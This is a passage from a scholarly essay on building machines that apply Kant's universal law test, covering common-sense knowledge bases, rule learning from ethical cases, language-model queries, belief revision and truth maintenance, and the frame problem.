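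A less obvious drawback is that programmers choose the facts with a verdict in mind. In each test case, Olson first describes the maxim as intuitively or clearly impermissible and then formalizes the facts "necessary for this case". The proofs show that these facts lead to the expected verdict, but not that a machine would reach the same verdict if somebody wrote the facts without knowing which maxim it would test.

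Builders could take their background facts from a general account of common sense, written once for all purposes. Some AI researchers hoped to produce one, and in 1987 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized their project in "A Critique of Pure Reason". The project assumes that we can state what people know before deciding how a program will use it. McDermott thought this assumption was plausible only if most thinking is deduction, and he argued that few interesting inferences are deductive.

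A bank manager may see repayments fall and conclude that borrowers are lying. This doesn't follow, even given a rule that lying makes repayments fall, because the borrowers may have lost their jobs. The manager is choosing the most likely explanation, which takes more than deduction from a list of facts about banks. Kant's test depends on such inferences because a bank has to find out about the lying before it stops lending.

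In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987), Doyle agreed that most reasoning is not deductive but thought McDermott gave up too much. John McCarthy, a founder of the logical approach to AI, conceded in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) that nobody had yet written down what people know separately from how they use it. In *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), he raised further problems, including the qualification problem, that nobody can list everything that might prevent an action from succeeding. He remained optimistic, mainly because of nonmonotonic reasoning, but warned that the work might take a long time.

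McDermott's objection is weaker against a machine for Kant's test than against a general store of common sense, because the builder knows what the facts are for. The machine needs them to work out whether an act would achieve its purpose if everyone did it. But a maxim can be about anything, so the facts still have to cover as much as common sense does.

The best-known attempt to write common sense down is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Lenat's *CYC* (1995) gives as examples that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter while half a table is not a table. By 1995, 100 person-years of work had produced about a million handwritten axioms. According to a Dignity Memorial obituary, Lenat estimated in 1986 that the project would need 350 person-years even to approach success. By the time he died, he and his collaborators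 had spent more than 2,000 person-years on it and written more than 25 million rules. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described Cyc as ready for practical use after 31 years.

By these figures, the project produced about 10,000 axioms per person-year up to 1995 and about 12,500 rules per person-year overall. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that having a large store of common sense did not make adding to it much faster. A team covering only lending would have a far smaller job and could probably do it by hand.

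### Rules learned from cases

Inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning that takes background knowledge and labeled examples and searches for logical rules that fit the labels. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, use it to teach a customer service chatbot which answers are unethical. Company codes of conduct require things like honesty but don't define what honesty means in a particular chat, and the learned rules are meant to fill this gap.

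A trainer types in a customer's question, the chatbot's answer and a verdict on the answer. The system first translates the sentences into the language of answer set programming. It then goes through the cases one at a time and revises its rules when they no longer fit. The builder also restricts the vocabulary. In this example, the rules can mention only whether an answer lacks supporting evidence, spreads a false belief or exploits the customer's emotions. The first five of the six printed cases go as follows:

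| Case | What the facts include about the answer | Trainer's label | Answers the rules now classify as unethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence | unethical | All answers |
| 2 | Evidence supports it | not unethical | Those without evidence |
| 3 | It tells the customer "without our product you become fat", exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | unethical | No change |
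| 4 | It exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | not unethical | Those without evidence and those that spread a false belief |
| 5 | It does neither | not unethical | No change |

After case 4 the chatbot has two rules:

```
unethical(X) :- answer(X), not_supportEvidence(X).
unethical(X) :- answer(X), spreadFalseBelief(X).
```

Dyoub and colleagues prefer this method to neural networks mainly because anybody can read these rules and trace them to the cases behind them. They also expect it to work better when examples are scarce, as examples of ethical judgments often are. They tried it on a small set of examples they made themselves and left a test in real chats for later.

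The cases also show how easily such a learner goes wrong. After case 1, the chatbot would classify every possible answer as unethical. In case 3, the facts include nothing about evidence, so the rule from case 2 does not yet cover the answer, and the chatbot has no rule against it until case 4. With negation as failure, the program would treat this missing information as a lack of evidence. The rule would then cover case 3, but it would also reject the answers in cases 4 and 5, which the trainer accepts.

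A single label can have a large effect too. Dyoub and colleagues want the chatbot to learn that it is wrong to manipulate customers by frightening or saddening them. But the trainer labels the answer in case 4 acceptable, although it exploits emotions, so no general rule against exploiting emotions can fit the cases. The chatbot cannot learn the more precise rule either, because the vocabulary has no word for manipulation.

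These are moral rules, and using them as background facts would give the machine some of the verdicts that Kant's test is supposed to produce. But a builder could use the same method to learn about lenders. From loan records in which lenders believed most applicants but not those who had gone bankrupt, the program might learn this default:

```
believed(X) :- promises(X), not bankrupt(X).
```

The rule may predict the behavior of today's lenders well and still fail in the universal-law world. All the records come from a society in which most borrowers repay, so they don't show the learner that trust depends on how common lying is. Given a world in which everyone in need makes false promises, the machine would predict that lenders still believe them, so it would permit Karli's false promise. The builder would have to add records from places or periods in which fraud was common, if such records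 exist.

### Test propositions

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) object to machines that learn right and wrong from people's behavior, because how people act does not show how they ought to act. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was soon repeating racist remarks. They instead start from an ethical principle and derive a *test proposition*, a statement that must be true for a planned action to be ethical. They use observation only to determine whether that statement is true.

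One of their three principles resembles Kant's universal law. Write C(a) for agent a's reasons, A(a) for the act, and C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a) for the plan of a person who takes those reasons to justify the act. The plan passes only if

◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

Here P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". In words, the agent must be able to believe that everyone could have the same plan while her own reasons still held and she acted on them.

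Suppose someone plans to steal a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. Kim and colleagues first replace "watch" with "item on display", since the thief would steal other things for the same reasons. If everyone stole whenever those reasons applied, shops would install security and he could no longer get away with it. One of his reasons would then be false, so the plan fails the test. Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners whether they would react this way.

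The second example is an ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip because it gets her there sooner. If all ambulances did this, other drivers might learn to ignore sirens, and observing drivers could provide evidence of whether they would. Because the principle determines what the builder has to find out, the builder can ask shop owners about theft without first writing down common sense in general.

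A survey can provide good evidence of what most shops would do, but the formula tests only whether the thief can rationally believe that success is *possible*. If 95 of 100 shop owners say they would install security, he may still hope to find one of the other five. To rule this out, a builder would have to replace "possible" with something like "to be expected". The survey would then support a default about a typical shop, with the usual questions about exceptions and thresholds.

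People are bad at predicting how they would react to situations they have never experienced. Shop owners know what theft is like, but few lenders have experienced a world in which every needy borrower lies. Records of past lending avoid this problem, but they mostly describe a society in which people repay.

Even accurate data can reflect prejudice. Suppose the records show that lenders do not believe people from a certain poor district, however honest they are. Karli lives there and plans to make an honest promise to repay a loan. Under Olson's rule, this fact about lenders contradicts her maxim, so the machine would forbid an honest promise because other people are prejudiced. Comparing the actual world with the universal-law world avoids this result, since lenders would not believe her in either.

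McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, doubts that machines can do what this proposal requires. They would have to judge what it is rational to believe, understand what people regard as a justification, and imagine a world in which everyone has the same plan. McDonald thinks this last task goes far beyond the pattern recognition that neural networks are good at. He adds that such networks can fail badly on unusual inputs, so even their reports about the actual world may be unreliable.

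McDonald's point about imagination is out of date, because language models can now describe such worlds on request, though the descriptions may not be accurate. Two of his other objections don't depend on the state of the technology. Following Powers, he argues that Kant's test needs supplementary principles with exceptions, and Kim and colleagues provide none. Their formula also tests only whether an action would remain possible, so even with better data about the world it would not rule out a plan to ignore people in need, which Kant rejects as a contradiction in the will.

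McDonald also thinks that Kim and colleagues separate facts from values too sharply. A program might learn to tell humans from other things in a photograph, but philosophers disagree about what makes something a *person*, and the concept may be purely normative. This matters most for Kant's formula about treating people as ends, but it also affects the universal law test, because somebody has to decide who counts as "everyone".

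### Asking a language model

Sanwoolu accepts that AI systems lack practical judgment, which on this account is the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule and to revise the rule if it doesn't fit. A person who promised Toby $5,000 under duress would use practical judgment to see that "always keep promises" needs revising. Sanwoolu argues that transformer models have a functional equivalent. Their attention mechanism weighs the words of a text against one another, so a model can interpret "lies" differently in "Speak no lies" and "He lies down". Sanwoolu compares this to how a person brings a particular case under the right general concept, and concludes that a model could also pick out the morally salient facts when it forms a maxim.

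The argument is too quick to draw conclusions about morality from evidence about grammar. To distinguish the two meanings of "lies", a model needs to know which words tend to occur together. To recognize that duress matters, it needs to represent somehow why people hold each other to promises. The same mechanism may be able to do both, but the first ability is poor evidence for the second, so we would have to test the second directly.

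Sanwoolu does offer a small demonstration with Google's model Gemini. The prompt stated that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked for his maxim and whether it could be universalized. Gemini answered that the maxim was to use an inefficient oven although it wastes energy, and that it failed because resources would quickly run out if everyone used inefficient appliances. Asked for other possible maxims, it gave three:

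- To use whatever appliances are available, however inefficient they are. Gemini expected this to fail.
- To use the oven because one cannot afford a better one. Gemini thought this might pass or fail, depending on how one framed it.
- To use the oven this once but work toward a more sustainable solution. Gemini thought this was more likely to pass.

Sanwoolu takes the second maxim as a sign of sensitivity to a relevant fact, economic disparity. But the prompt did not mention Harry's income, so Gemini's output added a fact that might be relevant rather than picking one out of a description. Such additions are useful to a builder looking for exceptions. The third maxim looks like the kind of tailoring that Kantians worry about, because the words "this once" help it pass.

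Gemini also misused its background fact. Harry wanted bread, and even if inefficient ovens would deplete resources, he would still get it, at least until the fuel ran out. On the practical reading, there is a contradiction only if the shortage would stop him from baking. Sanwoolu notices that Gemini is reasoning about consequences and stresses that its answers only simulate moral deliberation.

Sanwoolu suggests improving models by having them observe a Kantian agent, such as a doctor who looks for a drug that treats a patient's diabetes without causing other harm. The model would learn which features of a patient's history matter and whether the doctor's maxim could be a universal law. Kim and colleagues would probably object that a model trained this way copies the doctor's mistakes along with their judgment. It is safer to ask the model only for facts, such as what lenders do when fraud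 is common, and have a separate program run the test. People could then read each fact before the program used it.

That arrangement works only if models state generalizations correctly and identify when those generalizations fail. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, found that language models tend to interpret a sentence as an obligation if it contains a word like "must" or "should", even when people do not. Adding a few examples with reasoning to the prompt reduced the effect. In Kant's test, this bias could lead a machine to treat a fact as a duty. For example, it might store "You must be awake to eat" as a moral rule, although the sentence states a necessary condition for eating.

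Park and colleagues measured how models interpret obligations, not exceptions. To test how a model handles exceptions, a builder could ask it whether a lender will believe a borrower who promises to repay, then add one fact and ask again. In one group of questions the fact would be a real exception, such as an earlier fraud, and in a second group it would be irrelevant, such as the borrower's birthday. A good model would change its answer only in the first group, and the builder should count missed exceptions separately from needless changes. A third group would describe a society in which most such promises are false. This group is the closest to Kant's test, and a model could fail it despite doing well on the other two.

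### How people talk about a practice

A language model learns about lending mostly from what people have written about it. According to Lenat, people seldom write down facts such as that a person must be awake to eat, because stating them to someone else would probably be confusing or insulting. A model can infer many of these missing facts from stories that take them for granted, so their absence is no longer the obstacle it once seemed. But how often a statement appears is still a poor guide to how often it is true. Newspapers report frauds far more often than they report loans repaid on time, while a bank's brochure may describe only satisfied customers.

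Official texts can also mislead. A model trained on the timetables of Millgram's airlines would learn when planes are supposed to arrive, but it would need arrival records to learn when they actually do. Similarly, a builder who wants to know how often borrowers keep their promises should prefer repayment records to anything people write about promising.

Text is better evidence about trust, because whether a lender believes Karli depends partly on what the lender has heard about borrowers. People who read many reports of fraud may become suspicious even if fraud is rare. Text also describes situations that loan records don't, as in histories of financial panics and novels about swindlers, and these descriptions may help a model predict what would happen if false promises became common.

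Philosophers have discussed Kant's example of the false promise for more than two centuries, and most of their summaries repeat his claim that nobody would believe such promises if everyone made them. A model that gives the same answer may be repeating Kant rather than using anything it has learned about lenders. A builder could check this by asking about a practice that philosophers have not written about, such as neighbors borrowing tools and leaving a note saying when they will return them.

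### When societies differ

Kim and colleagues describe drivers who pull out of a side street without waiting for a gap in the traffic. In some parts of the world, other drivers expect this and make room. Elsewhere they don't, and pulling out could cause an accident. The designer of a self-driving car would therefore need to collect local views about acceptable driving. Kim and colleagues use this information to work out which driving policy does the most good overall. This calculation belongs to a different principle from the one that resembles Kant's.

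The universal law test by itself would handle cases that depend on local driving customs badly. Suppose a driver's maxim is to pull out without waiting in order to get to work sooner, in a city where nobody expects it. If everyone did this, drivers would come to expect it and make room, as they already do elsewhere, so the maxim passes. The same reasoning would permit driving on the left in France in order to arrive safely, because everyone else would be on the left too in the universal-law world. The machine therefore has to use local facts earlier, when it checks whether the act achieves its purpose in the actual world. Driving on the left in France fails that check because other drivers there keep to the right.

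Other differences between societies persist when everyone adopts the maxim. Lenders in one town might rely on a borrower's word, while those in another lend only if a relative guarantees the loan. In the first town, the machine forbids Karli's false promise as before. In the second, her promise doesn't affect whether she gets the loan, whether or not everyone adopts her maxim, so the machine should ask her for a new one, as in the case of the watch. A Kantian can accept this variation because the machine applies the same principle to different facts.

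A language model trained on text about both towns may give a single answer about "lenders" that is wrong for each town. The builder should therefore name the town in the question and store the town as a condition of the default. If Karli lives in one town and asks for a loan in the other, the facts about the lender's town are the relevant ones, because her plan depends on how the lender will react.

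## Accepted maxims as a revisable knowledge base

A machine that runs the universal law test judges one maxim at a time. But people live by many maxims, and these may be impossible to follow together even if each one passes. The third view Powers describes addresses this problem. It holds that ethical deliberation follows a logic similar to that of belief revision, the theory of how beliefs should change to take in new information and stay consistent. The machine stores the maxims it has accepted and tests each new one for coherence with them.

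Dyoub and colleagues complain that it is "unclear how such an update can be accomplished". However, Powers cites *Knowledge in Flux* (1988) by Peter Gärdenfors, a founder of belief revision theory. The theory includes several update procedures, and the choice between them affects which maxims the machine rejects.

### Expansion, contraction and revision

Gärdenfors, Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson published the standard version of the theory, known as AGM after their initials, in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), it grew partly out of attempts to formalize changes in norms, which makes it more reasonable to apply it to maxims. But people who have since applied it to norms have had to modify it considerably.

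AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that contains all its own logical consequences. Cn(X) means everything that follows from X. K can change in three ways:

- *Expansion*, K + p, adds p and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes sentences until p no longer follows.
- *Revision*, K \* p, adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

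A revision is a contraction followed by an expansion: K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. For example, if you learn that a bank has closed, you first stop believing that it is open and then add that it has closed. Revision has six basic postulates:

| Postulate | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K \* p = Cn(K \* p) | The result contains its own consequences. |
| Success | p ∈ K \* p | The result contains the new sentence. |
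| Inclusion | K \* p ⊆ K + p | Revision adds nothing that expansion would not add. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K \* p = K + p | If there is no conflict, nothing goes. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K \* p | Only a contradictory input can produce a contradiction. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K \* p = K \* q | Wording makes no difference. |

A machine could satisfy all six postulates even if it discarded all its earlier beliefs whenever a new sentence contradicted any of them.

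The success postulate is a problem for Powers's third view. A machine that obeyed it would accept every new maxim and change the old ones to fit, so it would hardly be testing the new maxim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several procedures without this postulate. In *semi-revision*, the machine adds the new sentence and then restores consistency by giving up either that sentence or some of the older ones. In *screened revision*, which Makinson proposed, some beliefs form a protected core, and the machine accepts a new sentence only if it is consistent with the core.

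### Three maxims that conflict only together

Karli owes Jan $100, due on Friday. Her brother will lose his apartment unless he finds $100 for the rent by the same day. Karli has exactly $100 and can get more by Friday only by borrowing. She is considering three maxims:

- **Repay:** I will pay my debts on time, to keep my lenders' trust.
- **Help:** I will pay the rent for a relative who can't, so that he keeps his home.
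- **No loans:** I will never borrow again, to stay independent of lenders.

Each of these seems to pass the universal law test on the practical reading. Karli can follow any two of them this week, but not all three.

The simplest coherence test rejects any maxim that conflicts with those the machine has already accepted. The machine then accepts the first two maxims it receives and rejects the third.

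| Maxim that arrives last and is rejected | What Karli does on Friday |
|---|---|
| Repay | She pays her brother's rent and leaves Jan waiting. |
| Help | She repays Jan, and her brother loses his apartment. |
| No loans | She borrows $100 and pays both. |

Karli's situation is the same in every row. The only difference is the order in which somebody entered the maxims.

Under AGM revision, the machine instead keeps the newest maxim and has to drop something older. If No loans arrives last, the store already contains Repay, Help and the fact that Karli can do both only by borrowing. Dropping any one of these would restore consistency. But adopting a maxim doesn't give Karli another $100, so the builder has to protect the facts from revision. The machine must still choose between Repay and Help, and the postulates do not determine which to drop. It could drop both, but this would give up more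 than it needs to.

### Ranking the maxims

In AGM, such choices depend on a ranking called *epistemic entrenchment*, where p < q means that q is more entrenched than p. When a person has to give something up, they give up less entrenched beliefs first. Gärdenfors proposed that people should keep the beliefs most useful in inquiry, so a law of nature should usually outrank a single observation.

The ranking has to satisfy five postulates. It is transitive. If p entails q, then q is at least as entrenched as p, because nobody can consistently give up q and keep p. A conjunction is as entrenched as its less entrenched part. Sentences that the person does not believe rank lowest, and only logical truths rank highest. Together these imply that any two sentences are comparable. Huber (2014), in *Belief Revision I*, gives the formula for revising with such a ranking:

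K \* p = Cn({q : ¬p < q} ∪ {p})

In words, keep every belief that is more entrenched than the denial of the new sentence, add the new sentence, and draw the consequences.

A builder could rank the three maxims No loans < Help < Repay. If the machine uses semi-revision and gives up the lowest-ranked maxim in a conflict, it rejects No loans whatever order the maxims arrive in. The ranking would not be enough under AGM revision, because the Success postulate would still force the machine to accept No loans if that maxim arrived last.

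Even with semi-revision, the order in which maxims arrive can matter if the machine deletes the ones it rejects. Suppose Karli has a maxim of visiting her mother on Sundays. She then adopts a more important maxim of working all day every Sunday to save money, so the machine deletes the visiting maxim. Later she adopts a still more important maxim of never working on Sundays, to protect her health, and the machine deletes the working maxim. The visiting maxim no longer conflicts with anything, but it has already been deleted. If the machine had received the same three maxims in the opposite order, it would have kept the visiting maxim.

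To prevent this, the machine can store every maxim that has passed the universal law test, including those it is not using. After each change, it goes down the ranking from the top and accepts each maxim that is consistent with those it has already accepted. The result then depends on the ranking and the facts, but not on the order in which the maxims arrived.

Somebody still has to supply the ranking. *Belief Revision* notes that such orderings could reflect personal preferences even for ordinary beliefs. Usefulness in inquiry is no guide to ranking maxims, and putting Karli's debt to Jan above her independence is a judgment about what matters more. The universal law test gave a reason to rank a rescue above a lunch, but it helps less here. Karli could pay Jan late to help her brother, refuse to help her brother so that she can pay Jan, or borrow honestly to do both, and none of these plans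 clearly defeats its own purpose if everyone adopts it.

Doyle (1991), in *Rational Belief Revision*, objects that a complete ranking requires more information than AI systems usually have. Doyle instead uses partial preferences, which may come from several sources and may conflict, and allows more than one revision to be equally good. Karli could settle her case if she knew that Repay and Help both matter more than No loans, even without knowing which of the two matters more. But Doyle also proves that no method of revision based on partial preferences can meet every desirable condition for combining them rationally. The result is related to social choice theory in economics, which studies how to combine the preferences of many people.

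The machine also needs a ranking it can use after the first revision. In Huber's example, Sophia believes that Tuesday will be rainy, that Wednesday will be sunny and that weather forecasts are always reliable. She learns that the forecast is for rain on both days and, based on her ranking, gives up the belief that Wednesday will be sunny. But Tuesday turns out to be sunny. Either she misheard the forecast or forecasts are not always reliable, and she cannot use AGM to choose between these explanations, because the first revision produced a new set of beliefs without a new ranking. Later theories revise the ranking along with the beliefs, though in different ways. A machine that accepts maxims over many years would need one of these theories, or a person who keeps the ranking up to date.

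### When a fact proves false

Changing a fact is different from changing a maxim because earlier verdicts may depend on the fact. Suppose the machine stores the strict fact that lenders pay only borrowers they believe, but new loan records show that some lenders pay anyone who leaves collateral. The stored fact is then false, and the machine must determine which verdicts to reopen.

Under Olson's rule, new strict facts can overturn permissions but not prohibitions. Removing a strict fact leaves every permission in place, because fewer premises cannot yield a new contradiction, but it overturns a prohibition if every derivation of that prohibition used the removed fact. If the machine replaces a false fact with a true one, it has to check both permissions and prohibitions.

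Prohibitions are easier to check than permissions because each has a proof that lists the facts it uses. The machine can look up every prohibition that depends on the old fact about lenders. A permission rests on the absence of a proof and has no such list, so the machine may have to recheck every permission when it adds a fact, which takes more computation as the store grows. If the facts include defaults, adding or removing one can change a verdict from permitted to prohibited or the reverse.

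Which verdicts the machine should reopen also depends on when the fact was false. Belief revision theorists distinguish revision, where a person learns more about an unchanged world, from updating, where the world has changed. If lenders never needed to believe borrowers, the machine should reopen every earlier verdict that assumed they did. If lenders began accepting collateral in March, a verdict about a promise made in February may still be right. One solution is to attach a date to every fact.

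Finally, the machine must not store its verdicts as if they were facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two independent basic beliefs. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes that Ms. Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it, while Bob expects her not to. A machine that stored "Karli may not promise falsely" as a basic belief would, like Abe, keep that belief after losing the facts that supported it.

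To avoid this, the builder can use a *belief base*, which contains only the sentences the machine holds independently. The machine derives everything else from these sentences, and a conclusion disappears when they no longer support it.

### Retracting a verdict step by step

Programs called truth maintenance systems keep track of this support. Shapiro (1998) explains in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* that the kind Jon Doyle introduced in 1979 records a justification for each conclusion, naming the statements that directly produced it. The system labels a statement "in" if the machine currently accepts it and "out" if not. A conclusion may have several justifications, and some justifications require another statement to be out.

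In the following example, Karli wants travel money. Otto wants money and wants his sister to believe that he will repay her. "The law" is that everyone who needs money makes false promises.

| Statement | Justification | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1:** Lenders pay only borrowers they believe. | Assumption | in | out |
| **A2:** Under the law, lenders do not believe promises. | Assumption | in | in |
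| **C1:** Under the law, a false promise brings in no money. | A1 and A2 | in | out |
| **C2:** Under the law, a false promise reassures no lender. | A2 | in | in |
| **V1:** Karli may not make her false promise. | C1 | in | out |
| **V2:** Otto may not make his. | C1, or separately C2 | in | in |
| **T1:** Karli's maxim needs a new test. | V1 is out | out | in |

When the builder retracts A1, the system proceeds as follows:

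1. It labels A1 out.
2. C1 depends on A1 and has no other justification, so the system labels C1 out.
3. V1 and V2 both used C1. V1 has no other justification and goes out. V2 stays in, because the law would still prevent Otto from reassuring his sister.
4. T1 requires V1 to be out, so T1 comes in.

The builder should correct the fact about lenders before running the new test. Until the builder replaces the retracted fact, the machine cannot derive that Karli's promise would fail, and Olson's rule would permit the promise. If the builder adds that lenders pay only borrowers whom they believe or who leave collateral, and that Karli has no collateral, the machine can forbid the promise again.

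Another design records the assumptions behind each conclusion instead of the intermediate steps. V1 would then have the label {A1, A2} and V2 the label {A2}, so the machine could immediately identify which verdicts still hold without A1. De Kleer's *An Assumption Based TMS* also describes how such a system stores its inferences and the contradictions it has found, so that it does not have to work them out again. For Karli, it could store the fact that her three maxims clash whenever she has only $100. But Shapiro notes that the older design, which keeps the steps, is excellent for explaining conclusions, and Karli may want to know *why* her promise is forbidden.

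In this example, the builder knew which fact to retract. More often, the machine will detect a contradiction among its facts with nothing yet to show which fact is false. Early programs removed entries one at a time, newest first, until the contradiction disappeared. Truth maintenance systems instead trace the contradiction to the assumptions behind it, which may be only three out of a hundred. They are less good at choosing which of the three to retract. Shapiro describes one system that leaves this choice to the user and another that follows a partial ranking supplied by the user.

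So facts need a ranking too, but there is usually evidence for how to rank them. A bank's ledger is a better guide to what the bank paid than a customer's memory. No similar evidence shows that Karli's debt matters more than her brother's rent.

### Does coherence make a maxim permissible?

A swindler's maxims can be consistent with one another. He makes false promises to get money, leaves town before the debts fall due and never lends to strangers. Belief revision theory aims at consistency rather than truth, and a machine that tested only for consistency with his earlier maxims would accept all three. Karli's three maxims, by contrast, each seem to pass the universal law test, but they conflict. Consistency with earlier maxims therefore cannot replace the universal law test, though it may be a useful second check.

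A more Kantian coherence test might imagine everyone acting on *all* the accepted maxims at once. Karli could decide never to borrow and to lend out her savings for interest, and a check on her own commitments would find no contradiction. But if everyone followed both maxims, she would have nobody to lend to, so the joint test would reject the pair. Most people see nothing wrong with a saver who earns interest and never borrows, so the joint test seems to forbid too much, as the ordinary test does when it forbids becoming a dentist.

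Wright gives a better Kantian reason for using belief revision, though it concerns the consistency of public laws rather than of an individual's maxims. Defeasible rules may appear to conflict indefinitely while a ranking elsewhere in the system prevents a contradiction. Belief revision makes each change to a law explicit, which Wright thinks may better suit Kant's demand for consistency. But a machine that reconciles Karli's maxims lacks the authority of a court or legislature, so this argument supports recording changes explicitly more than it supports using coherence as a moral test.

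Coherence tests can also protect a bad maxim that was accepted early. Suppose a sales program first accepts "I will tell customers whatever closes the deal", and then derives ten narrower maxims from it about hiding defects and inventing discounts. Somebody then proposes a maxim of telling customers about defects. Shapiro mentions a principle that a system should give up as little as possible. Rejecting the new maxim gives up only that one, while dropping the old one means giving up eleven, so by this principle the program rejects the new maxim and continues to lie to customers.

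Running the universal law test first would help, but the test might still have missed the bad maxim. A new machine has few facts from which to derive a contradiction, so it is most likely to accept bad maxims early on, when it also has the most time ahead to accept others that depend on them. The builder should therefore have the machine retest accepted maxims whenever it acquires relevant facts, and remove any that fail, even if many dependent maxims must be removed too.

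Always favoring the newest maxim would cause a different problem, because anyone able to enter maxims could overwrite the old ones. *Ethical Considerations for the Deployment of Logic-Based Models* warns that procedures satisfying the standard AGM postulates can differ in whether they keep or reject older information, which may introduce unintended bias. If a builder reports only that a machine satisfies the postulates, users still need to know how it treats older maxims.

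Kantians may object to revision because Kant insists in the *Groundwork* that the basis of obligation lies in pure reason, not in human nature or circumstances, so experience should not be able to correct it. The natural reply is that the machine revises its maxims and facts but not the test. Screened revision can express this by placing the test in its protected core. Learning that lenders accept collateral may change the verdict on Karli's maxim, but she must still be able to will that maxim as a law.

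This reply works well for facts about lenders, which nobody thinks pure reason can supply, but less well for particular duties. If the prohibition on false promises depends on what lenders do, it too can change with experience. A Kantian who regards the prohibition as necessary will not be satisfied that the *test* is permanent. She could answer that deceiving lenders is wrong for a further reason, such as Kant's principle that we must not treat people merely as means, but then the universal law test is no longer the only source of the prohibition.

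Protecting the test also carries a practical risk, because the machine's core contains somebody's encoding of Kant's principle, and that encoding may be wrong. Singh's first version was inconsistent until Singh added a condition, and that condition had its own problems. If the builder had put this encoding in a protected core, the machine would have rejected any information that conflicted with it, including evidence of the error. The machine should not be able to rewrite its own test, but its builders need to be able to correct their encoding and then retest every maxim the machine accepted under the old one.

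## Whether the frame problem returns

A machine that retests its maxims when it acquires relevant facts first has to recognize which facts are relevant. A change in a bank's opening hours doesn't require retesting any verdict about false promises, but several might need it if the bank stops checking who its borrowers are. People usually see such differences at once, but it is hard to explain how. Many philosophers call this difficulty the frame problem. The name originally referred to a narrower problem in logic, which researchers have largely solved without showing how a machine could tell what is relevant.

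### What an action leaves unchanged

McCarthy and Hayes (1969) introduced the frame problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* as a difficulty in describing actions. Suppose a program has two rules: painting an object gives it a new color, and moving an object gives it a new position. Somebody paints a red chair blue and then carries it into the garden. In classical logic, the program can conclude that the chair is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because the rules leave open whether moving a chair changes its color.

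The builder could add a rule, called a frame axiom, for each property that an action leaves unchanged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, M actions and N properties require almost M × N such rules. A model of lending with 50 kinds of action and 400 properties would need nearly 20,000, most of them as obvious as "signing a contract does not change the color of the bank's door."

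The event calculus has a law of inertia, that properties normally persist. This law can replace all the separate axioms about what each action leaves unchanged, such as the axiom that moving a chair does not change its color. Classical logic cannot express the law because the list of exceptions is open-ended. For example, moving a chair does change its color if you drop it into a vat of paint.

### The Yale shooting problem

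In the 1980s, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale showed that the inertia default can give the wrong answer even in a very simple story. Fred is alive and a gun is unloaded. Somebody loads the gun, waits, and then shoots at Fred. Shooting a loaded gun kills Fred and leaves the gun unloaded, and waiting has no effects. Everyone expects Fred to die, but in Reiter's default logic the story has two extensions:

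| Extension | After loading | After waiting | After shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead, unloaded |
| Anomalous | alive, loaded | alive, unloaded | alive, unloaded |

In the anomalous extension, the gun becomes unloaded for no reason during the wait. This can happen because the program may apply the defaults in any order. If it first assumes that Fred stays alive through the shooting, it can infer that the gun was not loaded, since a loaded gun would have killed him. It then drops the default that the gun stays loaded during the wait, because that default contradicts the inference. The sensible extension keeps that default and drops the one that Fred stays alive, but the logic has no rule for preferring this extension.

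The same thing can happen with a loan. Suppose Karli earns a bank's trust by repaying a small debt, waits a week, and then falsely promises to repay a large loan. The bank lends if it trusts her. In one extension she gets the money, while in another the bank's trust vanishes during the week and she gets nothing. A skeptical machine therefore cannot conclude that her false promise works even in the actual world. If the machine forbids only acts that work now and would fail under the universal law, it will permit this one.

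The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several ways that later logics avoid the anomaly. One is to minimize changes that have no cause. Fred's death has a cause and the gun's unloading doesn't, so only the expected outcome remains. The event calculus gets the same result by reasoning forward in time. Waiting doesn't end any condition, so the gun stays loaded. A full solution also has to handle simultaneous actions, continuous change and indirect effects, all of which occur when thousands of people make false promises at once. The encyclopedia nevertheless calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved", and Kant's test gives no reason to disagree, since it makes the model larger but doesn't require a new account of what persists.

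### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, introduces the broader problem with a story about three robots. The first learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out. The robot knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but does not infer that the bomb will come along.

The designers then build a robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the color of the walls. The last robot can label each consequence as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

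With the law of inertia, the second robot would not have had to prove anything about the walls. But a robot also has to decide which changes are worth working out, and the law does not help with that. The philosopher Jerry Fodor compares this to Hamlet's problem of knowing when to stop thinking. He argues that anything a robot knows could turn out to be relevant to the consequences of an action, just as evidence from any field may bear on a scientific hypothesis.

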